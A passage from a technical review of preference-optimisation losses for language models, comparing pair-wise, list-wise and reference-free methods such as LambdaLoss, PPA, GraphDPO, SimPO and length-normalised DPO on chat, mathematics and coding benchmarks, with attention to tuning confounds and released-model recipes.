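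How a loss uses the labels matters more in these results than whether it is point-wise, pair-wise or list-wise, since the list-wise softmax loss did much worse than either pair-wise loss. Squared error, cross-entropy and softmax treat the label values as targets, so they stop separating two responses once their scores fit the labels. If the judge were certain about every comparison, the top two of eight responses would have labels of about 0.94 and 0.81, and the softmax loss would be lowest when their scores differed by just 0.14. DPO and ListMLE use only the order of the labels and keep widening the gap between scores, and the hinge loss does the same until the difference reaches 1.

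Squared error also had an unreasonable target. With the study's β of 0.05, the average label of 0.5 corresponds to a log-ratio of 10, so training pushes a typical response, which the policy itself had written, towards being about 22,000 times as likely as before. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem but still scored 18 to 19 points below all-pairs DPO when judged by PaLM 2, so its result is better evidence against point-wise training than the squared-error result.

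Every loss used the same eight responses, β and learning rate. This makes the comparison simple, but the losses are not equally well tuned, since different losses can need different values of β. The models may also have had different numbers of updates, because the best checkpoint was chosen from each run.

### Weighted pairs or a list?

LambdaLoss had the highest score in every column. With PaLM 2 as the judge, it led all-pairs DPO by 1.2 points for summaries, where the 95 per cent intervals overlap, and by 3.1 points for dialogue, where they don't. Human raters who saw summaries from three models side by side chose the LambdaLoss summary as best 40 per cent of the time, the DPO summary 19 per cent and the ListMLE summary 16 per cent. Most of the lead over DPO disappeared with an 11-billion-parameter policy, where the figures were 27, 25 and 19 per cent.

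A third test used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations in which people ranked the responses. LambdaLoss won 27.1 per cent of comparisons, all-pairs DPO 25.5 and ListMLE 23.5. The test had only 155 prompts, so LambdaLoss's lead over DPO amounts to two or three prompts.

LambdaLoss is DPO's loss summed over pairs, with unequal weights that depend partly on the labels. Liu, Qin and colleagues give the example of two lists of three responses, one with labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. All-pairs DPO and ListMLE treat the two lists identically. LambdaLoss gives the comparison between the best and worst responses about 50 times as much weight in the first list as in the second.

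The other part of the weight depends on where the policy currently ranks the two responses. For the same difference in labels, a pair ranked first and second gets about 21 times the weight of a pair ranked seventh and eighth. When Liu, Qin and colleagues replaced either part with a constant, the results got worse on both tasks.

LambdaLoss weights each pair by a value that depends on the whole list, so it can be classed as either pair-wise or list-wise. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) lists it as pair-wise, while the published version of the same paper, *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025), lists it as list-wise. LambdaLoss's lead is therefore evidence that weighting pairs unequally helps, and only in a loose sense evidence that list-wise objectives outperform pair-wise ones.

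### Training on a measure of ranking quality

Permutative Preference Alignment (PPA), the method in Zhao and colleagues' paper, is further from a sum over pairs. It trains on normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which is a list's discounted cumulative gain divided by the highest value any order of the list could give. For the stale-bread answers, with labels of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the correct order has an NDCG of 1. Swapping the two best answers lowers it to 0.97, and swapping the best with the worst lowers it to 0.75.

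NDCG depends on ranks, which stay constant under small changes in the scores and then jump, so it has no useful gradient. PPA replaces the ranks with a table of soft assignments, in which entry (i, j) is roughly the probability that response j has rank i. After scaling, so that every row and every column adds up to 1, the entries have the form

$$\hat P_{ij}=a_i\,b_j\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{(K+1-2i)\,s_j}{\tau}\Big)$$

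where a_i and b_j are the scaling factors and τ sets how soft the assignments are. The multiplier K + 1 − 2i is positive for high ranks and negative for low ones, so responses with high scores move towards the top. PPA's loss is minus the NDCG computed from these soft ranks.

All scores are 0 when training starts. Expanding the formula around that point shows that PPA pushes each response in proportion to its gain, 2^ψ − 1, minus the list's average gain. The four bread answers get pushes in the ratio 3 : 1.8 : −1.2 : −3.7. All-pairs DPO starts with 3 : 1 : −1 : −3 whatever the labels are, so it pushes the best answer three times as hard as the second-best even when their labels are nearly equal.

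LIRE (2024) starts similarly. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, LIRE multiplies each response's softmax probability by its reward and trains the policy to raise the total. The resulting push on each response is its probability times its reward minus the list's average reward, with the subtraction done first. They call LIRE point-wise because the order of the responses in the data doesn't affect the loss. But the push on each response depends on the others' rewards, so LIRE is not point-wise in the sense of treating each response independently.

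*Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) also trains on an approximation of NDCG, and supports this choice with the finding that NDCG correlates more strongly with human-preference win rates than the training targets of earlier methods do. But a good measure of finished models isn't necessarily a good training loss. Zhao and colleagues found that win rates tended to fall as the soft ranks came closer to true NDCG. They suggest that exact ranks force large distinctions between good responses with similar labels, and that the gradient disappears wherever a small change in score leaves the ranks the same.

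#### PPA against losses on pairs

Zhao and colleagues started with nine responses to each prompt, four from UltraFeedback and five that Meng and colleagues had generated with a Llama 3 model. ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored all nine. They then built a list of eight from the two highest-scoring responses, the two lowest-scoring and four of the remaining five.

Several models were trained on these lists, and each was scored by its win rate against its own starting point. The table gives results for Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral 7B, with a separate preference model and AlpacaEval as judges. The 2024 version has the Mistral results, including average answer length.

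| Loss | Responses used | Qwen: preference model | Qwen: AlpacaEval | Mistral: preference model | Mistral: AlpacaEval | Mistral: length relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 2 | 60.8 | 58.0 | 71.9 | 74.8 | 1.06 |
| Best against each other response | 8 | 60.3 | 58.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 1.32 |
| All pairs | 8 | 63.8 | 57.2 | 85.3 | 82.8 | 1.27 |
| Hinge, all pairs | 8 | 63.3 | 61.0 | 84.1 | 83.3 | 1.24 |
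| LambdaLoss | 8 | 62.3 | 58.7 | 85.1 | 86.1 | 1.38 |
| ListMLE | 8 | 63.0 | 57.1 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 1.26 |
| ApproxNDCG | 8 | 61.5 | 58.2 | 82.0 | 85.8 | 1.55 |
| PPA | 8 | 64.3 | 61.6 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 1.35 |

PPA had the highest average over four measures for both models, but it beat the next-best method by only 0.5 points on Qwen (the hinge loss) and 0.1 on Mistral (LambdaLoss). The preference model judged 1,968 prompts, so each of its win rates for Qwen has a standard error of about 1 point. ApproxNDCG, a different smooth version of NDCG, had a lower average than all-pairs DPO for both models, so PPA's results probably aren't due to the choice of NDCG alone. (The published Qwen table gives ApproxNDCG an average of 59.3, but its four scores average 58.5.)

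Answer length accounts for some of the differences in AlpacaEval win rates. Among the Mistral models trained on eight responses, the four with the longest answers all won at least 85.8 per cent of comparisons, and the three with the shortest won at most 83.5 per cent. Zhao and colleagues report win rates without AlpacaEval 2's correction for length.

PPA did better in two other tests. With Llama 3.1 8B, it led all-pairs DPO by 1.2 to 1.7 points on all three measures. When the preference model was the judge, PPA's answer beat DPO's 55.4 per cent of the time and LambdaLoss's 54.5 per cent of the time. Human raters preferred PPA's answer 55 and 54 per cent of the time, but they judged only 300 pairs across three match-ups, too few to distinguish those figures from an even split.

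LambdaLoss showed only part of the advantage it had in LiPO. It beat all-pairs DPO on average for Mistral and roughly matched it for Qwen, but for Llama it scored lower than all-pairs DPO on two of the three measures. ListMLE stayed close to all-pairs DPO on all three models, as it had in LiPO.

These comparisons were fairly well controlled. All the losses with eight responses used the same lists, and each run made one pass over the data with 128 prompts per update. Zhao and colleagues tried four values of β for most losses on Qwen and up to three on Mistral. The choice of β mattered as much as the choice of loss. On Qwen, all-pairs DPO ranged from 56.1 to 63.8 per cent depending on β. The training settings list a single random seed, so repeating the runs could change the order of the losses with the closest scores.

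### From two responses to eight

In LiPO, most losses improved when lists grew beyond two responses, but only LambdaLoss kept improving reliably as the lists got longer. Zhao and colleagues give exact figures for Qwen2-0.5B. The win rates below are for β = 0.1 and come from the preference model. Each shorter list contains the best response, the worst response and a random selection from the rest.

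| Loss | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 6 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 60.8 | 63.3 | 63.0 | 63.8 |
| ListMLE | 60.1 | 63.6 | 62.8 | 63.0 |
| Hinge, all pairs | 63.4 | 63.8 | 63.6 | 62.7 |
| LambdaLoss | 60.9 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 62.3 |
| PPA | 61.9 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 64.3 |

All-pairs DPO and ListMLE are the same loss when K = 2, so their scores of 60.8 and 60.1 are effectively from two runs of the same experiment. Differences of about half a point therefore mean little. For both losses, most of the gain came from increasing the number of responses from two to four. PPA improved up to six responses, and perhaps up to eight. The hinge loss did as well with one pair as with eight responses, so longer lists do not always help.

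The effect was much larger for Mistral. Its average score over four measures was 67.4 when it was trained on only the best and worst responses, and between 77.5 and 80.9 when it was trained on eight responses, depending on the loss. The number of comparisons among the eight made little difference. Comparing the best response with the other seven gave an average of 79.2, and comparing all 28 pairs gave 78.3. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the size of the list matters more than the number of comparisons.

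The gap of ten points or more is hard to interpret, partly because the single-pair model did best at β = 0.01, the lowest value tested. Its preference-model win rate rose from 61.3 to 71.9 per cent as β fell from 0.1 to 0.01, and an even lower β might have improved the model further. At β = 0.01, all-pairs DPO led the single-pair model by less than 1 point with the preference model, but still by 8 points on AlpacaEval.

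Second, the single-pair run used much less computation, taking three and a half hours compared with about twelve for eight responses. The losses on eight responses all took similar times, as expected when they share scores. A fair test of whether extra responses justify the extra computation would give the single-pair model three or four times as many prompts, or three or four times as many passes over the same prompts. Neither version of the paper includes such a run.

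### Answers that a program can check

When a program checks the answers, as it can in mathematics and programming, a larger K makes more prompts usable, in addition to giving more comparisons for each. A prompt provides no comparison if its responses are all right or all wrong. If a model solves a problem 90 per cent of the time, two attempts will include both a right and a wrong answer 18 per cent of the time, four attempts 34 per cent and eight attempts 57 per cent.

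Liu, Sun and colleagues tested GraphDPO, their loss for tied responses, in this setting. They used two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, one for mathematics and one for programming, and sampled eight new responses per prompt from the policy throughout training. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations across several random seeds.

| Method | What it compares | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS (programming) |
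|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | one best response against one worst | 87.1 ± 0.8 | 82.7 ± 0.4 | 68.4 ± 1.1 |
| PRO | a strict order of all eight | 88.8 ± 0.2 | 82.3 ± 1.8 | 68.8 ± 0.4 |
| LiPO | all pairs, with LambdaLoss weights | 89.7 ± 0.6 | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 69.0 ± 0.5 |
| GraphDPO | each response against all worse ones | 92.4 ± 0.3 | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.7 |

Another version of GraphDPO, which adds a verified solution to each list, scored up to 1.5 points higher. The other methods in the table don't train on those solutions, so the version without them gives the fairer comparison.

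PRO gained little over a single pair, probably because it has to rank tied answers in an arbitrary order. If six of the eight answers are right and two are wrong, 16 of the 28 pairs are ties. With K = 2, PRO and GraphDPO have the same loss when one answer is right and the other is wrong, and differ only on ties, which GraphDPO skips. With K = 2 and one matched seed, PRO scored 86.7 on GSM8K and GraphDPO scored 88.8. Skipping ties therefore seems to account for much of GraphDPO's lead over PRO, which was 3.7 points with K = 8.

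Ties can't explain the lead over LiPO. Liu, Sun and colleagues say that LiPO assumes a strict order, but LambdaLoss gives a pair with equal labels a weight of zero, so it skips ties too. The rank weights in LambdaLoss may lower its results here, because they give almost no weight to a pair in which a wrong answer sits just above a right one in the middle of the list. Uneven tuning could also explain the gap, since the paper gives one β per benchmark, ranging from 0.002 to 0.5, and doesn't report a separate search for each baseline.

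The most informative missing baseline is all-pairs DPO without the ties. On MATH, where β was 0.002, it would make nearly the same updates for each prompt as GraphDPO. At that β, even log-ratios that differ by 100 give scores that differ by only 0.2, and when scores are that close, both losses push right and wrong answers in the same proportions. Any large difference in results would have to come from how the two losses weight prompts, or from chance.

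The DPO baseline also looks weak. GraphDPO with K = 2, which is ordinary DPO that skips ties, scored 88.8 on GSM8K. DPO with a pair selected from eight responses scored only 87.1, although eight responses are far more likely than two to include both a right and a wrong answer. This may be because the DPO run also trained on arbitrary pairs when all eight responses tied.

Increasing the number of responses, K, from 2 to 4 raised GraphDPO's GSM8K accuracy from 88.8 to 92.0, and increasing it from 4 to 8 added only 0.4. PRO's accuracy was 86.7, 88.3 and 88.7 at the same three values of K. All methods in the main comparison had eight attempts per prompt, but training was online, so each policy learned from its own responses. The methods shared an optimiser and a learning-rate schedule, and trained until convergence instead of for a fixed number of updates.

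GSM8K and MATH have only right and wrong answers, so their lists have at most two levels. APPS lists can have more, because a program can pass only some of its tests. Liu, Sun and colleagues argue that the extra levels help, because GraphDPO improved on the starting model by 16.8 points for prompts with two levels, 25.9 for three and 36.2 for four or more. But the two-level group contains 329 of the 400 prompts, and only 47 per cent of prompts had two or more levels, so the group must include over 200 prompts on which all eight attempts tied. Many of these were probably too easy or too hard for any method to improve much. The last group has only 13 prompts, and there is no such breakdown for the other methods.

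### Near-ties and the choice of pairs

Reward models rarely give exact ties, but they give many near-ties, and the labels on those are the least reliable. The reward model in LiPO matched human choices on 73 per cent of summary pairs. Suppose that the true quality of eight responses and a reward model's errors are both normally distributed, and that the model orders 73 per cent of random pairs correctly. It will then correctly order the responses it ranks first and last about 94 per cent of the time, its top two about 62 per cent of the time, and its middle two about 57 per cent of the time.

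All-pairs DPO gives these comparisons equal weight at the start. As training separates the clearest pairs, their gradients shrink, and most of the remaining gradient comes from the pairs whose labels are closest to random. Even when the label is right, the loss pushes down the probability of a response that is almost as good as the best. Zhao and colleagues cite this as a cause of worse generation.

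Training only on the best and worst responses avoids unreliable labels, but the worst response may be off-topic or broken, so the policy learns to avoid something it would seldom write. The policy learns more from a hard negative, which is a rejected response that it is nearly as likely to produce as the chosen one. However, a hard negative is also more likely to be close in quality to the chosen response and wrongly labelled. Softmax-type losses such as GraphDPO's give hard negatives the most weight, so they are better suited to labels from a program that checks answers than to labels from a noisy judge.

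Comparing the best response with all the others is a compromise between using all pairs and comparing only the best with the worst. It includes hard negatives but leaves out near-ties among the middling responses. On Mistral, it did about as well as using all pairs. On Qwen, its preference-model scores were no better than those from comparing only the best with the worst.

Zhao and colleagues point out that developers who can train on only one pair per prompt could get the same loss on average by choosing the rejected response at random. Ranking theory also supports this over choosing the worst response, but these experiments don't compare the two methods with equal compute.

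LambdaLoss and PPA keep all the responses and use the label values to reduce the influence of near-ties, which works only if the size of a label difference is meaningful. Zhao and colleagues found little change when PPA used the labels directly as gains instead of 2^ψ − 1, so the exact gain function matters little. Both losses would also give extra weight to a judge's confident mistakes.

### Why MPPO ranked the losses differently

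In the MPPO experiment, ListMLE scored 5.4 on Arena-Hard and the best pair-wise loss scored 21.6. Neither LiPO nor Zhao and colleagues found a gap nearly that large between ListMLE and pair-wise losses. The most obvious difference between the experiments is the scale of the score. DPO's log-ratio adds up over tokens, so two responses can differ by 60. With β = 0.05, that gives a score difference of 3, enough for ListMLE to assign a high probability to one order. MPPO's average likelihoods differed by less than 0.4, and MPPO had no β to enlarge the differences.

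The studies also differed in their labels and responses. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4's coarse scores, which often tie, while the other two studies used continuous scores from reward models. Xie and colleagues took their four responses from a mixture of other models. LiPO's eight all came from the policy before preference training, and at least half of each of Zhao and colleagues' lists came from a single Llama 3 model. ListMLE may do badly with answers from much weaker models, since it pushes hardest on the worst response.

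List length is a less likely cause, because ListMLE did about as well as all-pairs DPO at K = 4 in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Tuning could matter more, since changing β alone shifted ListMLE's result on Qwen between 56.1 and 63.0 per cent.

MPPO's Pair-MNS scored only 5.1 on Arena-Hard, but Zhao and colleagues' comparison of the best response with each of the others, which has the same form, did about as well on Mistral as comparing all pairs. The form itself is therefore unlikely to have caused the low score. An experiment could show how far the results hold without a reference model by running ListMLE, Pair-MNS and all-pairs DPO on the same lists, with average log-likelihood as the score and β tuned separately for each.

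## Reference-free against reference-based methods on benchmarks and in released models

SimPO made reference-free training popular in 2024 by beating DPO on chat benchmarks. But it differs from DPO in three ways: it drops the reference model, divides each response's log-probability by its length, and adds a target margin. Experiments that change one of these at a time have produced much less consistent results, and several open projects have adopted the division by length while keeping the reference model.

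### SimPO's lead over DPO

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO and seven other methods in four settings. In the two base settings, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on UltraChat and then trained them on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. In the two instruct settings, they started from the publicly released instruction-tuned versions of these models. Each instruct model generated five responses to each prompt, and the best and worst, as scored by the ranking model PairRM, formed a training pair.

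The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. R-DPO is DPO with an added penalty on length.

| Method | Reference model | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | yes | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| R-DPO | yes | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| KTO | yes | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
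| RRHF | no | 11.6 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 31.3 |
| CPO | no | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| ORPO | no | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | no | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points. On Arena-Hard, its lead was 7.5 points for Llama 3 base but only 1.2 for Llama 3 instruct, where the confidence intervals overlap.

The Llama 3 base figures for RRHF and CPO are doubtful. A more detailed table in the same paper gives 10.8 for RRHF and 12.3 for CPO, and lists CPO's answers as the longest of any method, as they were in both instruct settings. The main table probably lists some results under the wrong methods. RRHF and CPO did worse than DPO in both tables.

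Dropping the reference model can't by itself explain SimPO's lead, because RRHF, CPO and ORPO also lack one and scored below DPO in every setting. Unlike SimPO, these three losses include an SFT term. When Meng and colleagues added such a term to SimPO in a later version of the Llama 3 instruct setting, its length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7 to 41.4 per cent. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ORPO improved when they removed its SFT term, so the term probably explains much of the older reference-free methods' poor performance.

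The ranking also depends on the benchmark. For Mistral instruct, RRHF, ORPO and CPO scored 18.1, 20.8 and 22.6 per cent on Arena-Hard, all above DPO's 16.3. CPO's answers there were more than 50 per cent longer than DPO's, but RRHF's and ORPO's were about as long as DPO's, so length explains only CPO's result.

Meng and colleagues tuned the baselines more carefully than most earlier papers had, but they gave SimPO a larger search. They searched four learning rates for every method, with three values of β for DPO and twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO, which allows up to 12 settings for DPO and 48 for SimPO. If all settings were equally good and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the larger search would raise the best score by only about 0.6 points. More importantly, a larger search is more likely to find a setting that really is better.

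### Separating the three changes

Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model but divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. With a for the policy's average log-likelihood and a_ref for the reference model's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm LN\text{-}DPO}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[a(y_w)-a_{\rm ref}(y_w)\big]-\beta\big[a(y_l)-a_{\rm ref}(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Removing the two reference terms from this loss gives SimPO with a margin of zero, so comparing the two losses isolates the effect of the reference model. Meng and colleagues tested both on the Mistral models, but in separate experiments, and did not comment on this comparison. LC is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

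| Loss | Reference | Divides by length | Margin | Base: LC | Base: Arena-Hard | Instruct: LC | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | no | no | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| DPO with a margin | yes | no | yes | 15.2 | 10.3 | 23.0 | 14.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | yes | yes | no | 21.0 | 15.2 | 21.7 | 15.6 |
| SimPO, γ = 0 | no | yes | no | 16.8 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 20.5 |
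| SimPO | no | yes | yes | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |

Dropping the reference had opposite effects in the two settings. For the base model, dividing by length while keeping the reference closed almost the whole gap between DPO and SimPO. Dropping the reference as well lowered the win rate by 4.2 points, and adding the margin raised it by 4.7. For the instruct model, dropping the reference raised the win rate by 9.2 points, and the margin added only 1.2.

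Meng and colleagues attribute the base result to a strong length bias in that setting's preference pairs, which dividing by length helps to correct. In the instruct setting, the chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths, so there was less bias to correct. This explains why dividing by length might not help there, but not why it lowered DPO's win rate by 5 points.

Poor tuning is a likely cause. Averaging over a few hundred tokens makes the log-ratio a few hundred times smaller, so length-normalised DPO needs a much larger β than DPO does. The paper lists search ranges for DPO, SimPO and the other baselines, but not for the two modified versions of DPO. The 9.2-point gain is therefore weak evidence that dropping the reference helps.

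The effect of removing the margin depends on how large it was. The best margin, γ, was 1.6 for the Mistral base model and 0.3 for the instruct model, so setting it to zero was a much smaller change for the instruct model. As Meng and colleagues raised γ, SimPO ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 first rose and then fell, so a model that ranks responses more accurately doesn't necessarily write better ones.

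Adding a margin to DPO did not improve the base model's score and lowered the instruct model's. A plausible reason is that the reference model already supplies an offset for each pair, so a constant margin helps only when there is no reference model.

### Mixing the reference back in

*RainbowPO* tests these components more systematically, on one model and one benchmark. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, usually for three passes over the data, on its own responses, which the reward model ArmoRM had scored. Both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B judged the responses on AlpacaEval 2.

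They also propose a loss that lies between SimPO and length-normalised DPO. In the same notation, it is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[a(y_w)-a(y_l)\big]-\alpha\beta\big[a_{\rm ref}(y_w)-a_{\rm ref}(y_l)\big]-(1-\alpha)\gamma\Big)$$

This is length-normalised DPO at α = 1 and SimPO at α = 0. For values in between, each pair's target mixes the reference model's offset with a constant.

| Loss, three passes | GPT-4 judge: LC | GPT-4 judge: raw | Llama judge: LC | Llama judge: raw |
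|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.9 | 42.3 | 57.8 | 58.0 |
| DPO, further tuned | 43.7 | 43.9 | 60.1 | 58.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 44.3 | 42.4 | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Length-normalised DPO with a margin | 42.8 | 41.4 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO with a mixed reference | 47.5 | 45.9 | 61.9 | 58.1 |
| SimPO, further tuned | 48.4 | 44.6 | 60.9 | 56.5 |

Mixing raised the length-controlled win rate of length-normalised DPO by 3.2 points with GPT-4 as judge, but by only 0.5 with Llama. The mixture scored about a point lower than the further-tuned SimPO on the length-controlled win rate judged by GPT-4, but higher on the other three measures. In the complete RainbowPO method, which also scales each pair by how uncertain the reference model is about its tokens, removing the mixture lowered the length-controlled win rate from 51.7 to 50.5 with GPT-4 as judge and raised it from 63.9 to 64.6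 with Llama. Mixing some of the reference model back in may help a little, but the benefit isn't clear enough to justify tuning another constant.

The ranking of SimPO and length-normalised DPO also depends on the judge. SimPO scored 4.1 points higher with GPT-4 as the judge, after correcting for length, but length-normalised DPO scored half a point higher with Llama. The SimPO run had additional tuning, so even its lead under GPT-4 doesn't cleanly measure the effect of dropping the reference model.

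Adding a fixed margin to DPO, which already uses a reference model, again failed to help, and performance fell steadily as the margin increased. The researchers conclude that SimPO's margin, γ, is a substitute for the reference model and not a separate improvement.

SimPO's lead over DPO was smaller after more training and tuning. After one pass over the data, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 48.0 per cent and DPO's was 38.0. After three passes and more tuning, SimPO's was 48.4 and DPO's was 43.7. The gap in raw win rates shrank from 3.8 points to 0.6. Meng and colleagues used one pass for every method because it generally worked best in their preliminary tests. This may have understated DPO's performance. But the extra passes triple DPO's training time, so SimPO remains the better choice here for a developer with a small compute budget.

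Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods over a wide range of hyperparameters. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the methods' scores on AlpacaEval 2 differed by less than a point. This suggests that part of SimPO's original lead came from the choice of hyperparameters.

### SimPER and RMiPO

SimPER has no β or margin to tune. RMiPO is Liao and colleagues' version of SimPO, which sets the margin separately for each pair. Their results table gives length-controlled win rates for both methods in the four settings of the original SimPO comparison. It also includes ε-DPO, which keeps the reference model and adjusts β for each pair.

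| Method | Reference model | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | no | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| SimPER | no | 22.4 | 37.8 | 25.2 | 48.5 |
| RMiPO | no | 22.3 | 38.1 | 25.2 | 49.1 |
| ε-DPO | yes | 22.0 | 35.6 | 26.0 | 46.4 |

SimPER and RMiPO always score within 0.6 points of each other, so RMiPO's per-pair margin adds little over SimPER's simpler loss. ε-DPO beats SimPO in all four settings and has the highest score for Llama 3 base. The best recent methods with and without a reference model are within 3 points of each other in every setting.

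The improvements over SimPO are less certain than they look. Liao and colleagues write that they tuned every baseline extensively, but their AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench figures for DPO and SimPO exactly match those in the 2024 paper. Their table also repeats the Llama 3 base result for CPO that seems to belong to another method. They probably copied these rows. If so, the table compares new training runs with runs from two years earlier. SimPER's 25.2 for Llama 3 base also matches the figure Xiao and colleagues published, so it doesn't look like an independent replication.

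SimPER's practical advantage is that it needs fewer runs. Liao and colleagues report that one run on four A800 GPUs takes about 6.2 hours with SimPO and 6.9 hours with SimPER. Trying twelve combinations of β and γ with SimPO would take 74 hours at each learning rate. RMiPO has more settings than SimPER, namely a β and upper and lower limits for the margin. Its developers claim only that these need no manual tuning for each task.

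### Knowledge and mathematics

Preference optimisation can raise scores on chat benchmarks while lowering them on other tasks. When Meng and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, both DPO and SimPO lowered accuracy in all four settings.

| Method | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
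| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| KTO | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |

The Llama 3 instruct model lost about 18 points with either method. CPO and ORPO, which did badly on AlpacaEval 2, mostly preserved or improved arithmetic, probably because of the SFT term that also seems to hurt them in chat. Adding that term to SimPO raised its GSM8K accuracy from 55.7 to 64.1 per cent, while its chat win rate fell by 12 points.

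Other abilities changed less. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, DPO and SimPO stayed within 2 points of the starting model. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, SimPO scored higher than the starting model in every setting, by 14 points for Llama 3 base. Averaged over six tests, including these three, DPO and SimPO were never more than 0.6 points apart, so SimPO's lead in chat didn't extend to a general lead in ability.

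Much of the damage depends on the learning rate. Users of the released Llama 3 SimPO model complained that it had become worse at mathematics and factual questions, so Meng and colleagues repeated the training at lower rates.

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, LC | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
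| SimPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The model saw no worked examples in these tests, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the previous table. The middle rate gave two-thirds of the chat gain and lost only 1.5 points in arithmetic. Choosing settings by AlpacaEval 2 alone would have selected the model that had forgotten the most.

The trade-off was nearly absent in Google's Gemma 2 9B. DPO and SimPO barely changed its arithmetic and knowledge scores, but raised its length-controlled win rate from 51.1 per cent to 67.8 and 72.4 per cent respectively. Their Arena-Hard scores were nearly equal, at 58.9 and 59.1. The SimPO version also improved on the original model in human votes, rising from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena. The ranking can't be used to compare SimPO with DPO, because the researchers submitted only their best SimPO model.

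Liao and colleagues found that DPO, which uses a reference model, followed explicit instructions better than the reference-free methods SimPO and SimPER. With Llama 3 instruct, DPO scored 67.6 on IFEval, compared with 65.0 for SimPO and 65.9 for SimPER. With Mistral instruct, the scores were 51.8, 46.9 and 47.1, respectively. But SimPO's average over six tests was slightly higher than DPO's for both models.

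### Choices in released models

Tülu 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, released with their training data and methods. Before choosing a recipe, its developers compared losses on UltraFeedback, starting from an early fine-tuned version of the model. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports the following scores, averaged over a broad set of tests that includes knowledge, mathematics, coding, safety and chat.

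| Method | β | Learning rate | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |
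| Length-normalised DPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |

Length-normalised DPO had the best score and was the only one of these methods to improve on the SFT model. But it had six attempts, while SimPO had two and DPO had one. Its six scores span more than 10 points and average 54.1, which is below DPO's single score. Only three of the six are higher than DPO's. The experiment shows that length-normalised DPO can work well with the right settings, but not that it would still beat SimPO or DPO if they were tuned as much.

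Both SimPO runs scored about 3 or 4 points below the SFT model on an average that gives little weight to chat. This fits the arithmetic losses that Meng and colleagues saw, which a lower learning rate might have reduced.

The final recipe used length-normalised DPO with β = 5 and one pass over the data for both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. Dividing β by the response length multiplies the summed log-ratio by 0.025 for a 200-token response, which is within the usual range of β for ordinary DPO, and by 0.0005 for a 10,000-token response. A single β can therefore suit both short answers and long reasoning, which is a practical advantage of averaging, with or without a reference model.

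The reference model also accounted for only a small part of the total computing time. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on eight H100 GPUs. If the reference model's forward pass accounts for a fifth of the computation, dropping it would have saved about two hours, far less time than the search for good settings must have taken.

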